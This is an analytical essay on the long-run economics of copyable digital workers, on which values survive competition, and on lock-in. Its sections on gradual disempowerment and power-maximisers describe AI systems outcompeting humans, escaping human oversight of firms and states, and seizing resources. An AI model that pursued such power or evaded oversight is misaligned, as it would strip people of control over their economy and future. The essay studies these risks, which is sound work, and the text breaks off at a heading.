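How fast wages fall depends on how strongly they react to the number of workers. Imagine an economy with 100 digital workers and a fixed stock of land and machinery. Output grows only with the square root of the number of workers, because each new worker has less land and machinery to work with. Workers receive half the output and the owners of the land and machinery receive the other half, so the wage falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of workers.

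| Workers | Daily wage | Total wages | Workers' surplus after running costs | Income of the owners of land and machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

A hundredfold increase in workers removes the whole surplus, leaving the workers nothing after paying for their hardware and energy, even though total output rises tenfold. That increase takes fewer than seven doublings, or less than seven months if the number of workers doubles every month.

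More land and machinery would raise the wage only briefly. If the stock of both doubled, twice as many workers could earn 1 each, and copying would soon supply them. Running costs might also rise if hardware or energy became scarce. The wage would then stop falling at a higher level, but the extra would go to the suppliers of hardware and energy.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, reached this result by asking what a single upload would agree to. He imagines a contract lawyer who has no particular wish for copies of herself, but someone offers to pay for one. She might well accept if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. If wages are far enough above that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. A lawyer who reasons this way keeps making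 copies until wages fall to her minimum.

Wages would fall nearly as far even if most uploads refused to copy themselves. If a few uploaded lawyers are willing to be copied and can't collude to keep wages up, lawyers' wages fall to about the lowest that any one of them accepts. Many of the earlier lawyers then lose their jobs even though there are more lawyers than ever, and copies of one person make up a large fraction of the profession. The same can happen in occupations where no upload is trained, because a copy can borrow money to learn the trade.

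Wages could stop falling at what Hanson calls a values limit, where almost no capable upload thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. Otherwise they would fall to subsistence, where a further cut in living standards would make workers so much less productive that they couldn't afford even the lower standard. Hanson expects wages to fall past the values limit, because uploads who accept low pay will make the most copies. But he doesn't expect workers to become as poor as possible, since they would keep any leisure that improved their work enough to cover its cost. Uploads at subsistence also wouldn't have to be hungry or cold, and they could relax in whatever virtual surroundings they liked if the simulations were cheap enough. In his later work on ems, Hanson expected most of them to be copies of about a thousand people and to barely cover their costs while working half or more of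 their waking hours.

The result also depends on competition among those who make the copies. In the table, the workers' total surplus peaks at 2,500 workers, so a family of copies that controlled the whole supply would stop copying at that number and earn 2 each. Hanson suggests that some families might centralise copying decisions to control prices. High training costs would give them a reason to do so, just as software companies charge more than an extra copy costs to make so that they can recover development costs. Such a family could keep its higher wage only until a rival trained its own workers.

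### Present wealth as an exception

In the blog post *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson applies similar reasoning to descendants of any kind. Like Assadi, he thinks income per head can't keep growing forever. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. People in rich countries now have fewer children, but some groups, such as the Hutterites, a North American religious community, grow much faster. Hanson thinks that unless strong central controls prevent it, such groups will eventually outgrow the economy and bring income per head back to near subsistence. He calls the present a "dreamtime", in which people are rich enough to act on beliefs and values that don't help them survive or reproduce.

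Among humans, the return to subsistence is uncertain, because it requires some fast-growing group to maintain its birth rate and retain its members for many generations, and children often leave the communities they grew up in. Copying removes much of this uncertainty, since a copy starts out with all its parent's values.

The argument therefore depends on unrestricted copying and a shortage of something other than labour. The workers end up poor only if there is also no effective redistribution, and some forms of redistribution would not be effective. Suppose a government taxes the owners of land and machinery to pay every worker in the table 0.5 a day. Copying then continues until the wage falls to 0.5. By then there are 40,000 workers, no better off than the 10,000 were, and the payments use up the owners' entire income. A payment to a fixed list of people, or one that each family of copies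 had to divide among its members, would avoid this problem.

### Human wages

Humans would have to compete with workers that can be copied. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson adds machine workers to a standard growth model. While computers are expensive, they do only a few jobs and make the human work around them more valuable, so wages rise with output. Once computers can do most jobs, the human wage can't exceed the cost of renting a computer that does the same work. That rent covers interest on the computer's price and the value it loses during the year. If the interest rate and the rate of price decline are both steady, the rent is a constant fraction of the price. When computers halve in price every two years, wages do too, and they could fall below what a human needs to live on.

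In this model wages can rise for a long time before they fall, so two centuries of machinery and rising pay are weak evidence about wages once machines can do nearly everything. Human wages might not fall if customers will pay extra for service by a real human, perhaps for the status it brings. If customers spend a constant share of their income this way, human wages keep rising with output.

Under assumptions that Hanson considers conservative, machine workers would make world output double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Suppose a woman earns 50,000 a year from her job and 5,000 from a small share of the world's capital, and reinvests enough to keep that share constant. After six years, her wage has halved three times, to 6,250, and her income from capital has doubled four times, to 80,000. Her total income is below its starting level for nearly five years, but much higher by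 the end of the sixth. A neighbour with the same job and no capital earns only 6,250 after six years.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion about wages. He assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. Some work is a "bottleneck", meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy. Other work is "supplementary", which might include crafts and hospitality. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work because automating it would waste computing power that has better uses. For both kinds of work, a worker's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them.

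Output then grows in proportion to computing power but wages do not, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher figure for the brain, 10 billion people would provide about one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

Yet in the same model, total wages never fall below their level before AI. A representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If the economy is efficient, moving them there can't increase total output, so they must already earn at least as much outside it. Workers in particular occupations can still lose heavily, especially if an advance in software suddenly automates the last task that only they could do.

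The two economists differ largely over which other resources are scarce. Workers in a zone without AI would have to bid against the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about wages fails in that case, but he expects AI to expand the supply of such resources. He adds that wages and land rents taken together would still rise. That would benefit workers who own land, but tenants could be worse off.

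Both models broadly imply that a digital worker's wage equals the value of the hardware it runs on, and that the hardware's owner collects this wage as rent. Humans keep their wages because they own the brains they work with.

### What the wage leaves open

In the last row of the table, 10,000 workers each earn 1 a day, and another 10,000 a day goes to the owners of land and machinery. The calculation doesn't determine who those owners are. One family that likes palaces might own everything, or every human might have an equal share. The workers earn 1 a day either way, but if the family owns everything, many of them build palaces. If the owner is instead a foundation that wants wilderness and takes half the land and machinery out of use, the wage is still 1, but there are only 5,000 workers.

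A competitive equilibrium therefore depends on how property is initially divided as well as on technology. The subsistence wage is good evidence that strong competition makes one feature of the future predictable. It is much weaker evidence that strong competition leads to a single long-run outcome, because that would also require all owners to want the same things, or only one kind of owner to survive.

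Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would make initial ownership matter far more than it has so far. When rich people accumulated machinery in the past, each extra machine was less useful than the last because there weren't enough workers to operate it. Returns on capital fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Once machines can operate themselves, this correction disappears. Capital's share of income, historically 20 to 40 per cent in developed countries, would rise towards 100 per cent.

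Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, apparently, well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If every American held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the figure for income to around 0.75. They expect it to go higher, because the main asset of many poorer households is a house, which contributes nothing to an automated economy, and 42 per cent of Americans own no shares. They suggest that income inequality might settle at, say, 0.95 if everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, faced the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

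Under those equal conditions, a family that began with a thousandth of the world's capital would still have a thousandth of it centuries later. Countries would also roughly keep their starting positions, because poor ones could no longer catch up by combining cheap labour with imported equipment. But conditions are unlikely to be equal. If one fortune grows by 6 per cent a year and another by 5 per cent, the first catches up in about 230 years even if the second starts nine times as large, so persistent differences in saving could matter more than initial wealth.

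Trammell and Patel say their argument belatedly vindicates the economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed that inequality tends to grow without strong redistribution. A reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), separates the claim that labour's share of income will shrink from the claim that a global tax on capital is needed. If everyone owned an equal amount of capital, labour's share could fall to zero without creating any inequality. Hanson made a related point in 1994, when he argued that most humans would gain from uploads if they held a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and recommended diversifying in advance.

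### Whether owners would keep control

Initial ownership can shape the future only if owners keep what they have. Trammell and Patel consider a stable world in which the rich can pass their wealth to their heirs. *Dos Capital*, another reply to their essay, points out that they also implicitly assume the universe will keep supporting humanity.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that human owners would stay in control. They argue that economies and states serve human interests largely because they need human labour. In the United States, about 60 per cent of output goes to labour, and consumers, who earn most of their money by working, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Even the worst regimes in history depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would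 have much less reason to represent its citizens.

Owners might keep their income but lose control over how their firms are run. Firms under strict human oversight would probably lose ground to rivals that let AI choose their investments and suppliers, so shareholders who insisted on oversight would earn less. The law might also stop protecting owners. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion and become wealthier still, and people with no labour to withdraw would find it hard to resist. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which humans remain rich but lose influence over the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", humans struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

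That last mechanism mainly threatens people without property. If AI systems bid up the price of land, tenants suffer but landowners get richer. To ruin the landowners, someone would have to seize or tax away their land, or trick them into selling it cheaply.

Hanson considered seizure of property in his 1994 article by asking why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight. He answered that they couldn't be sure which group would be next, and that some of their best friends are tall. He thinks violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommends letting uploads live, work and borrow through the same institutions as everyone else. This argument is less reassuring for humans who have stopped working and live on property and other claims. Pensioners live this way too, but they vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners, whereas a digital worker that earns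 only its running cost has little prospect of becoming an owner. Hanson's case that humans would gain relies on uploads paying a large part of their wages to human investors, which would give the uploads a reason to want different rules.

Owners can delegate decisions without losing control, as shareholders already do when they leave most choices to managers. But they have to be able to notice when a manager ignores their wishes, and replace that manager. Kulveit and colleagues think AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee closely. AI managers that reliably did what their owners wanted would solve part of this problem. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems is not enough, because firms and states would still face pressure to reduce human involvement.

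*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while the economy still needed human labour, people would keep the bargaining power their work gives them. Wages would also stay above the cost of running a machine, so this objection applies equally to the economic models.

If human owners lost control of the land and hardware, the officials, companies or AI managers that took over would still have the owners' 10,000 a day to spend, and they would not all spend it the same way. Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss of human influence effectively irreversible. If so, early decisions about what AI managers pursue and whom they answer to could affect the long run much more than today's property titles.

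## Which values survive competition

Those who control the land and hardware of a digital economy can spend their income in many ways, some of which leave less to reinvest. An owner who builds palaces will have fewer machines next year than a neighbour who buys machines. If both continue for long enough, the neighbour's tastes will determine most of what happens in the economy, even if nobody takes anything from the palace builder.

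### Small differences in growth

The usual description of this process is the replicator equation, which, according to *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), the mathematicians Taylor and Jonker introduced. Let x be a group's share of all resources, g its growth rate, and ḡ the average growth rate of all groups, weighted by their shares. Then:

rate of change of x = x(g − ḡ)

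A group's share rises as long as it grows faster than the average. For any two groups, the ratio of their sizes is multiplied by e^(d × t) after t years, where d is the difference between their growth rates. If one group grows one percentage point a year faster than the other, d is 0.01, and over 1,000 years the ratio grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

If the faster group starts with a millionth of the total, it still has only about 2 per cent after 1,000 years. It reaches half after about 1,380 years and 99 per cent only 460 years later. An observer who saw only the first thousand years might conclude that the group would never matter.

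Values affect the result only through growth. Two groups with opposite ideals and the same growth rate stay in the same proportion forever. When growth rates differ, the duration of the difference matters as much as its size, so an advantage of 0.1 percentage points over 10,000 years has the same effect as one of a full point over 1,000 years. A group also has to pass on its values, or its growing wealth will end up serving other values. Its growth advantage has to last too. If a group loses that advantage as it becomes more common, several groups can coexist.

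### Patience and accurate beliefs

The wealth of owners who earn the same return can still grow at different rates because they spend different fractions of it. In the simplest models, the fraction an owner spends each year equals their discount rate, which is higher for less patient people. If investments return 5 per cent a year, the wealth of an owner with a discount rate of 1 per cent grows by 4 per cent a year, and that of an owner with a discount rate of 3 per cent grows by 2 per cent. After 500 years, the ratio of the first owner's wealth to the second's has grown by a factor of about 22,000.

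*On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) models an economy in which the return on capital falls as households save more. Suppose three households have discount rates of 2, 3 and 5 per cent. The first keeps saving as long as capital returns more than 2 per cent, and its saving makes capital more plentiful until the return falls to that level. At that return, the other two prefer spending to saving, so they run down their capital until they have none. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. A household with a discount rate of 2.1 per cent would also lose its capital, but more slowly.

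The result requires households that live forever, or heirs who are exactly as patient as their parents. It also assumes no taxes, no bad luck and no borrowing against future wages. If households could borrow this way, the impatient ones would eventually owe their wages as well. Human families don't fit these assumptions well, because thrifty parents often have extravagant children. Digital minds might fit better, since they need not age and can make exact copies of themselves. And if copying has pushed wages down to running costs, owners who lose their capital have little other income.

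Markets may also select for accurate beliefs, an idea economists trace to Milton Friedman. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) gives the intuition that when traders disagree, those with accurate beliefs win money from the others when the events they consider likely happen, which they tend to do.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. One trader knows this and another thinks the coin is fair. Before each toss, both bet all their wealth, split between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe. The ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, each time the coin lands heads, and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, each time it lands tails. After 500 tosses with 300 heads, the ratio is about 24,000 times its starting value.

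This kind of selection doesn't always favour accurate beliefs, and the economists Blume and Easley studied when it does. It requires complete markets, in which people can bet on or insure against every possible event. If nobody offers a bet on a flood, a trader who knows the true risk of floods can't profit from it. The better-informed trader's beliefs must also be correct or become correct. Patience can outweigh accuracy, too. In the example, the mistaken trader falls behind by about 2 per cent per toss. But if there is one toss a year, and the mistaken trader spends 1 per cent of their wealth annually while the other spends 4 per cent, the mistaken trader ends up with nearly all the wealth.

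Selection can also favour tastes that have no obvious connection with power, such as wanting to keep up with the neighbours. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that in a growing economy with complete markets, less risk-averse investors survive, other things being equal. More risk-averse investors dislike changes in their spending, so they have a reason to spend more now if they expect to be richer later. If risk aversion is above a certain level, the survivors are the investors with the strongest habits, meaning those who most judge what they have against a standard set by others. Presumably they save more because they expect that standard to rise.

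Selection for patience doesn't seem to have got very far in the present economy. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson points out that financial returns have long been well above growth rates, so a nation or religion with a long view could have used them to buy influence over the future cheaply. He asks why so few have done so. One possible reason is that a child has only half of each parent's genes, which would make parents discount the future by a factor of about two per generation, or 2.8 per cent a year if a generation lasts 25 years. Another is that groups have learned not to trust people with long-term plans, or with large funds they could steal. Hanson leans towards a third, that cultures are still learning to plan ahead and have so far managed it only in a few areas, such as winning religious converts.

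A reader replied that ageing explains most discounting of the future, since people have less reason to save for a time when they will be old. Neither ageing nor shared genes would make digital minds less patient, so the shortage of very patient owners today is weak evidence that they would be rare in a digital economy.

Patience and accuracy are useful for almost any purpose, so a patient, well-informed owner might want palaces, wilderness or a great many happy minds. If selection acted only on these two traits, it would determine when owners spend but have little influence on what they buy.

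### Drudgery and empty minds

Bostrom describes two scenarios in which selection also changes the minds themselves. In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads hand over their thinking to hired modules. Modules that follow a common standard gain an advantage because they work better together.

Bostrom sees no good reason to assume that the most efficient bundle of abilities would be about the size of a human mind. It might be if, for example, a language module only worked well with a mathematics module tailored to it. But human minds developed under the limits of neurons, and designers who can copy modules and connect parts of different brains would not face those limits.

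In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers may still be conscious, but they no longer do anything worth doing for its own sake. People enjoy humour, games, art and friendship because liking them helped their ancestors. In a digital economy, the most competitive way of life might be constant, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

Many animals and people do things with no direct use, which suggests that play could survive. A peacock's tail signals fitness because it is hard to maintain, and a poem or a party can be a signal too. Bostrom doubts that signaling would do much to protect such activities. Many displays serve to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. Auditors might be able to inspect a mind directly, just as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. Some signals also have little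 value in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

Bostrom claims only that both scenarios are possible. How likely the second is depends on who pays for leisure. A digital worker that spends one hour in ten on music must charge about 11 per cent more for its work than one that never stops. If wages only cover running costs, it can't find buyers unless the music makes it better at its job. But an owner with income from land or hardware could pay for minds to play music all day. The likelihood then depends on whether owners who spend their income this way can survive.

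### Settlers at the frontier

Values that don't favor expansion may have the most trouble surviving where there are still unclaimed resources. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson argues that space settlers who travel too slowly, stay too long in one place or choose not to reproduce will be outnumbered by others. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) turned this idea into a mathematical model.

In the model, a colony grows at one star for a while and then launches probes, called seeds, towards others, though some die on the way. Settlers have varied or changeable values, each colony chooses its own strategy, and the first seed to reach an empty system gets it. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a prior claim to a system. Enforcement seems especially hard when the leading seeds travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

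Suppose each hop covers a distance x and takes T years, including the time spent growing. At the front of the wave, where all the systems ahead are empty, the average number of a colony's seeds that survive is roughly:

G = the colony's resources ÷ (cost of a seed × launches needed for one survivor)

The settlers at the very front are those who maximize x/T while keeping G at 1 or more. If G were above 1, some of them could trade growth for speed and pull ahead.

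For example, a colony might grow for 50 years and then launch 1,000 seeds at half the speed of light. If the seeds fly 20 light years, each has a 1 per cent chance of surviving, so on average ten survive. The hop takes 90 years, including the growth period, and the settlers advance at 22 per cent of the speed of light. A rival colony does the same but sends its seeds 30 light years. With the same risk per light year, each has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving, so on average one survives. That hop takes 110 years, but the rivals advance at 27 per cent of the speed of light. After 10,000 years they are about 500 light years ahead, but they have used everything they produced to stay there.

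The best strategy in the model is wasteful in the same way. A colony may grow enormously, but only one of its seeds founds another colony. Toughness is so valuable that a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. Selection also favours infinite patience about investments whose returns keep up with the wave, which resembles Becker's result.

Hanson finds that settlers could still leave whole regions with large unused resources and isolated unsettled systems, because few would remain far behind the frontier and those who did would hurry to catch up. The model appealed to him partly because this could explain why a region that aliens had already crossed might look empty. It could also leave much for anyone who wanted to use resources instead of racing.

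Selection acts more strongly when settlement takes more hops. Settlers who crossed the galaxy in 30-light-year hops would go through more than 3,000 generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with launches over very long distances, which need few generations. If a civilisation sent a probe straight from its home to each distant galaxy, there would be only one generation and almost no opportunity for selection.

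Hanson (2008) also argues that which values survive depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict how other species behave from physical limits and selection because those species coordinate only locally.

### Competing now and spending later

One reply to Hanson's model is that settlers with aims other than expansion can spread about as fast. Suppose two civilisations start to spread at the same time, one wanting to fill the universe with rich, happy lives and the other wanting only to expand. The first can expand at nearly full speed until there is nothing left to reach, then use its territory to support those lives.

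Its probes would have to carry the instructions for that purpose, but any probe needs a huge amount of information about navigation and manufacturing. The extra instructions might slow it down by a trillionth. Over a journey of 10 billion light years, that would put it a hundredth of a light year behind, far less than the differences caused by chance events such as meteorite collisions.

The growth formula gives a similar result. A disadvantage of a trillionth per year changes the ratio of two groups by only about 1 per cent over 10 billion years. In an endless universe it would eventually be decisive, but our universe is expanding and galaxies beyond a certain distance are already out of reach, so the competition will end. As that end approaches, the first civilisation also has less and less reason to use up resources for speed. Hanson has accepted that patient settlers could secure a large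 share this way, though he thinks they would need a great deal of foresight and self-control.

The strategy-stealing assumption extends this reply to competition in general. Suppose people with good values control 99 per cent of all resources and an AI with other values controls the rest. The people can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group can copy the AI's strategy. By symmetry, they should expect to end up with about 99 per cent of all resources. They might do better by working together.

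The symmetry depends on people being able to recognise a good strategy and follow it. Someone who can't understand what a more capable AI is doing can't copy it. People who care mostly about the next few decades won't save for the distant future, so those who do care about it will have more influence. If this happens only once, the loss is limited because the remaining long-term savers can still keep pace. But it could still be large if most of humanity is among those who fall behind.

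Bostrom adds a reason why even people who care about the distant future might not save enough. A million people may all want happy minds to exist long after they are gone, but each can make only a tiny difference, so each spends their money on something else and the minds never exist. All of them would have been better off if everyone had paid into a common fund.

### Bargains with power-maximisers

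Carlsmith distinguishes losses that every party would like to avoid from conflicts that one party does not want to avoid. For an example of the first, suppose two settlers are competing for ten galaxies, each containing 100 units of usable resources. A settler can travel faster by burning 40 units in every galaxy it takes. If both do this, neither gets ahead, and each ends up with five galaxies and 300 units. If both hold back, each gets 500 units. But if only one burns resources, it reaches all ten galaxies first and gets 600 units, leaving the other with nothing. Both would welcome a binding agreement to hold back, but without one, both will burn resources.

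Now suppose one settler cares only about how many galaxies it reaches. An equal split gives it five whether or not anyone burns resources, so it has no reason to agree to hold back. It might agree in return for a sixth galaxy, which would leave the other settler with 400 units, more than it would get by racing but less than the 500 it would get with a partner that also dislikes waste. An actor that valued speed or consumption for its own sake could demand even more, or refuse any deal. Carlsmith makes the same point in *Consciousness and Competition*, a ForeCast podcast interview, where he says that people who want to use resources for something else are in a weak bargaining position.

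Moral limits can also be a disadvantage. Someone who refuses to lie, cheat or steal can't copy the methods of a rival who does. If the most productive political system relies on exploited workers, someone who cares about those workers can adopt it only by causing some of the harm they want to prevent. Actors who want to protect frail biological humans have a weakness that others lack, and actors who stop to think may lose to less reflective rivals.

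Intelligence does not guarantee good values either. Some philosophers hope that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and want to do it. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith responds by imagining that being wrong about one branch of mathematics made people more powerful. Strong enough selection for power would then produce minds that were excellent at everything else and wrong about that branch. A mind could likewise know what is right but have little motivation to act on it, if that motivation put it at a competitive disadvantage.

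Naming one set of values that has an advantage is enough to refute the strategy-stealing assumption in theory, and Carlsmith admits that he can choose the rival to suit his argument. The assumption fails in practice only if such a rival exists and gains some power. Power-maximisers might never arise, or others might stop them before they grow large, though he is disturbed by some of the restrictions this would require. He has also come to dislike his term for them, "locusts", because it makes a range of actors sound like a single pest. Some may value power only a little more than others do, and he would like agreements to include them where possible.

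### Successors who keep the values

Saving now and spending later also requires the eventual spender to want what the saver wanted. A civilisation may have redesigned its minds many times by then, and each redesign could change its values. Bostrom suggests a safeguard: before any major change, an upload copies itself and gives the copy the power to undo the change. But copies need time and resources to check each other's work, and new abilities can have unforeseen effects.

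An actor that only wants its successors to be numerous and powerful, whatever else they value, can adopt a promising new design at once, while its rivals are still testing whether the design would share their goals. If testing lowers the rivals' annual growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the less careful actor grows by a factor of 2.7 relative to them in 1,000 years and about 22,000 in 10,000 years. The rivals can't avoid this loss by copying its strategy, because the tests are how they protect what they want.

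Selection wouldn't favour complete indifference to what successors are like, though, because traits spread only if they are passed on. The two pressures together might favour an intermediate amount of care. Loose historical parallels include colonies that broke away from their parent countries but spread those countries' languages and laws widely. Similarly, the most powerful societies today are not the ones that have tried hardest to stop their members from changing their minds.

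How careful an actor should be may depend on its surroundings. Where many resources are unclaimed or many designs are untried, reckless actors can gain a lot by moving first. If all resources already have owners, the average actor cannot expand, and it misses fewer opportunities by checking its successors carefully. Values that need protection would therefore be most at risk at the frontier and safer in the settled regions behind it.

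An essayist who makes this argument thinks there is at least a 30 per cent chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how many resources the checks take. If advanced minds can verify a successor's goals with very few, checking may slow growth too little to matter before expansion ends. Today's AI developers can't verify the goals of their systems reliably, but that is weak evidence about what much more capable minds could do.

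### Keeping what one has saved

Savers can also lose their resources before using them. Bostrom warns that if power-maximisers became strong enough, they might rob everyone else or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Those who spend part of their income on happy lives could rob others too, but since they would be less productive, he expects them to lose more resources than they gain.

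Even a war over resources might not eliminate people who want more than growth. Bostrom sees no reason why everyone with humane interests should be on one side and everyone else on the other. Alliances would probably be mixed, and if advanced minds could commit themselves permanently, an alliance might promise security to anyone who joined it. Some people who wanted more than growth would then be on the winning side and could keep their way of life. This kind of competition need not end as it does among plants competing for the same ground, because plants can't make such agreements.

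Which values survive competition in space depends largely on whether defenders have the advantage. One reader of Carlsmith's talk estimated a probability of about 80 per cent that defence will take far fewer resources than attack. Star systems are far apart, so whoever arrives first can defend itself with a small part of its resources, while an attacker has to send far more across the distance. On this view, leaving power-maximisers unrestrained would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent.

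That calculation assumes that nothing is lost if defence is easy and everything is lost if it is not. But a strong defence only protects territory that someone has already claimed. If power-maximisers claimed 30 per cent of the galaxies first, the expected loss would be 44 per cent instead of 20. The reader offered the 80 per cent chance that defence is easy as a personal judgement, and noted that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets. The estimate also excludes vacuum decay, in which a small region of space changes state and the change spreads, destroying everything it reaches. The reader thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that advanced actors could cause this. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about war in space.

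### How good a high-competition future might be

A world run by the most competitive minds need not be bad. Bostrom thinks it makes no basic moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so he doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans in the outsourcing scenario. He worries that nobody in that world might be conscious. Companies and states are already more complex than any of their members, but most people value them only for what they do for conscious beings. A society made up only of such structures could be enormously wealthy without anyone to enjoy the wealth.

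Whether competition would remove consciousness depends on what consciousness is for. If it comes with any mind that can model itself and the world, power-maximisers would almost certainly be conscious, because they would need to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit other intelligent minds. In his ForeCast interview, Carlsmith contrasts power-maximisers with real locusts and cancer, which don't plan ahead and often destroy what they live on. But he takes little comfort from sophisticated technology alone, and is more interested in the moral status of the minds that run it.

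Other good things might survive because they are useful. Minds that cooperate could do better than minds that don't, though Carlsmith points out that this gives them no reason to be kind to the weak. Pleasure may be tied to getting what one wants, but he is less sure of that than of the link between intelligence and consciousness. A competitive world could also be varied, like an ecosystem, instead of filled with copies of one design. He compares his attitude to how people feel about nature, which has both beauty and a great deal of suffering. He still thinks the chance that unrestrained competition would be terrible is high enough that people shouldn't simply let it happen.

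Hanson's account of poor uploads is less bleak, since the lawyer in his example agrees to be copied only if she expects the copies to find life worth living. But the same selection that lowers wages also favours originals with a low standard for what makes life worth living. The argument also doesn't apply to minds that someone else designs and copies without asking them.

One essayist, writing about careless successors, guesses that a future under continued competition would be about 10 per cent as good as one that humans controlled. Competition would at least tend to eliminate fanatics, such as a machine that wants only paperclips, because they must guard their goals through every redesign. The surviving minds would be more like an alien species, produced by a process somewhat like the one that produced us. The essayist thinks people could raise that 10 per cent by creating AI systems they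 would be glad to see succeed, for example ones that resemble human brains closely enough to share much of what people value.

The 10 per cent is an average that could cover very different possibilities. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that such a future is worth nothing, a 30 per cent chance that it is half as good as one under human control, and a 10 per cent chance that it contains enough suffering to be as bad as the second possibility is good. The average is still 10 per cent. Someone who cared most about preventing suffering would worry about the last possibility, while someone who cared most about happy lives might think the second worth working for.

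## Whether competition leads to one outcome or several

Some kinds of competition lead to one long-run outcome, or to several similar ones, from any starting point, but a very small model shows that others don't. The argument for acting on low-competition worlds assumes that strong competition works the first way. If it does, how AI systems began has no lasting effect, and creating systems that people would be glad to see succeed isn't worth the effort.

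### Two standards

Imagine firms that each use one of two standards, A or B, and do business with one another at random. Two firms earn 5 each if both use A and 4 each if both use B. If their standards differ, they earn nothing. Let p be the share of firms on A. A firm on A then earns 5p on average and a firm on B earns 4(1 − p), so A does better if:

5p > 4(1 − p), which means p > 4/9

If A starts with more than 4/9 of the population, its number of users grows faster than B's until B disappears. If it starts with less, B takes over, even though everyone would have earned more on A.

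Stronger selection speeds up the result without changing the winner. Suppose the payoffs are percentage points of annual growth. If A starts at 45 per cent, it reaches 99 per cent in about 270 years under the replicator equation. If A starts at 44 per cent, B reaches 99 per cent in about 290 years. With payoffs ten times as large, the same winners take 27 and 29 years.

Competition is as intense as it can be whether every firm uses standard A or standard B. In either case, a firm that switches on its own loses all its income. This pressure keeps the existing standard in place, so a highly competitive world can be very effective at preserving a standard that was adopted by historical accident.

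If A's users always earned 5 and B's users always earned 4, A would win from any starting share above zero. The starting point matters when an actor's success depends strongly enough on others doing the same thing.

Moving one firm in a hundred from B to A decides which of them wins in the long run if it takes A from 44 to 45 per cent, but it has no lasting effect if A already has 20 or 70 per cent. Someone who thinks every starting share is equally likely should expect the move to raise A's chance of winning by about one percentage point, because it would change the outcome in about one case in a hundred.

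### Increasing returns

In the 1980s the economist Brian Arthur studied how small accidents could decide between technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other.

Suppose buyers choose between technologies A and B. Each buyer values their favourite at 2 more than the other, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Those who favour A buy A unless B is more than 20 buyers ahead, and the reverse holds for those who favour B. The lead moves at random until one technology is 21 buyers ahead, after which everyone buys the leader, whatever their own taste. Reaching that lead takes 441 buyers on average, and each technology has an even chance of winning.

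Giving A seven extra customers early on would raise its chance of winning from a half to two-thirds, but giving it the same seven after B had pulled 40 ahead would have no effect.

If earlier buyers added no value, about half of all buyers would choose each technology in the long run, and seven extra customers would soon make no noticeable difference. The same happens if the added value stops growing early. For example, if it never exceeds 1, it can't outweigh a preference worth 2, so each technology keeps about half the market. Early purchases can therefore determine the outcome only if increasing returns are large compared with other differences between the options.

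Digital minds might often face such conditions. Selection would favour modules that follow a common standard, as in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, but an early accident could determine which standard became common.

### When chance erases history

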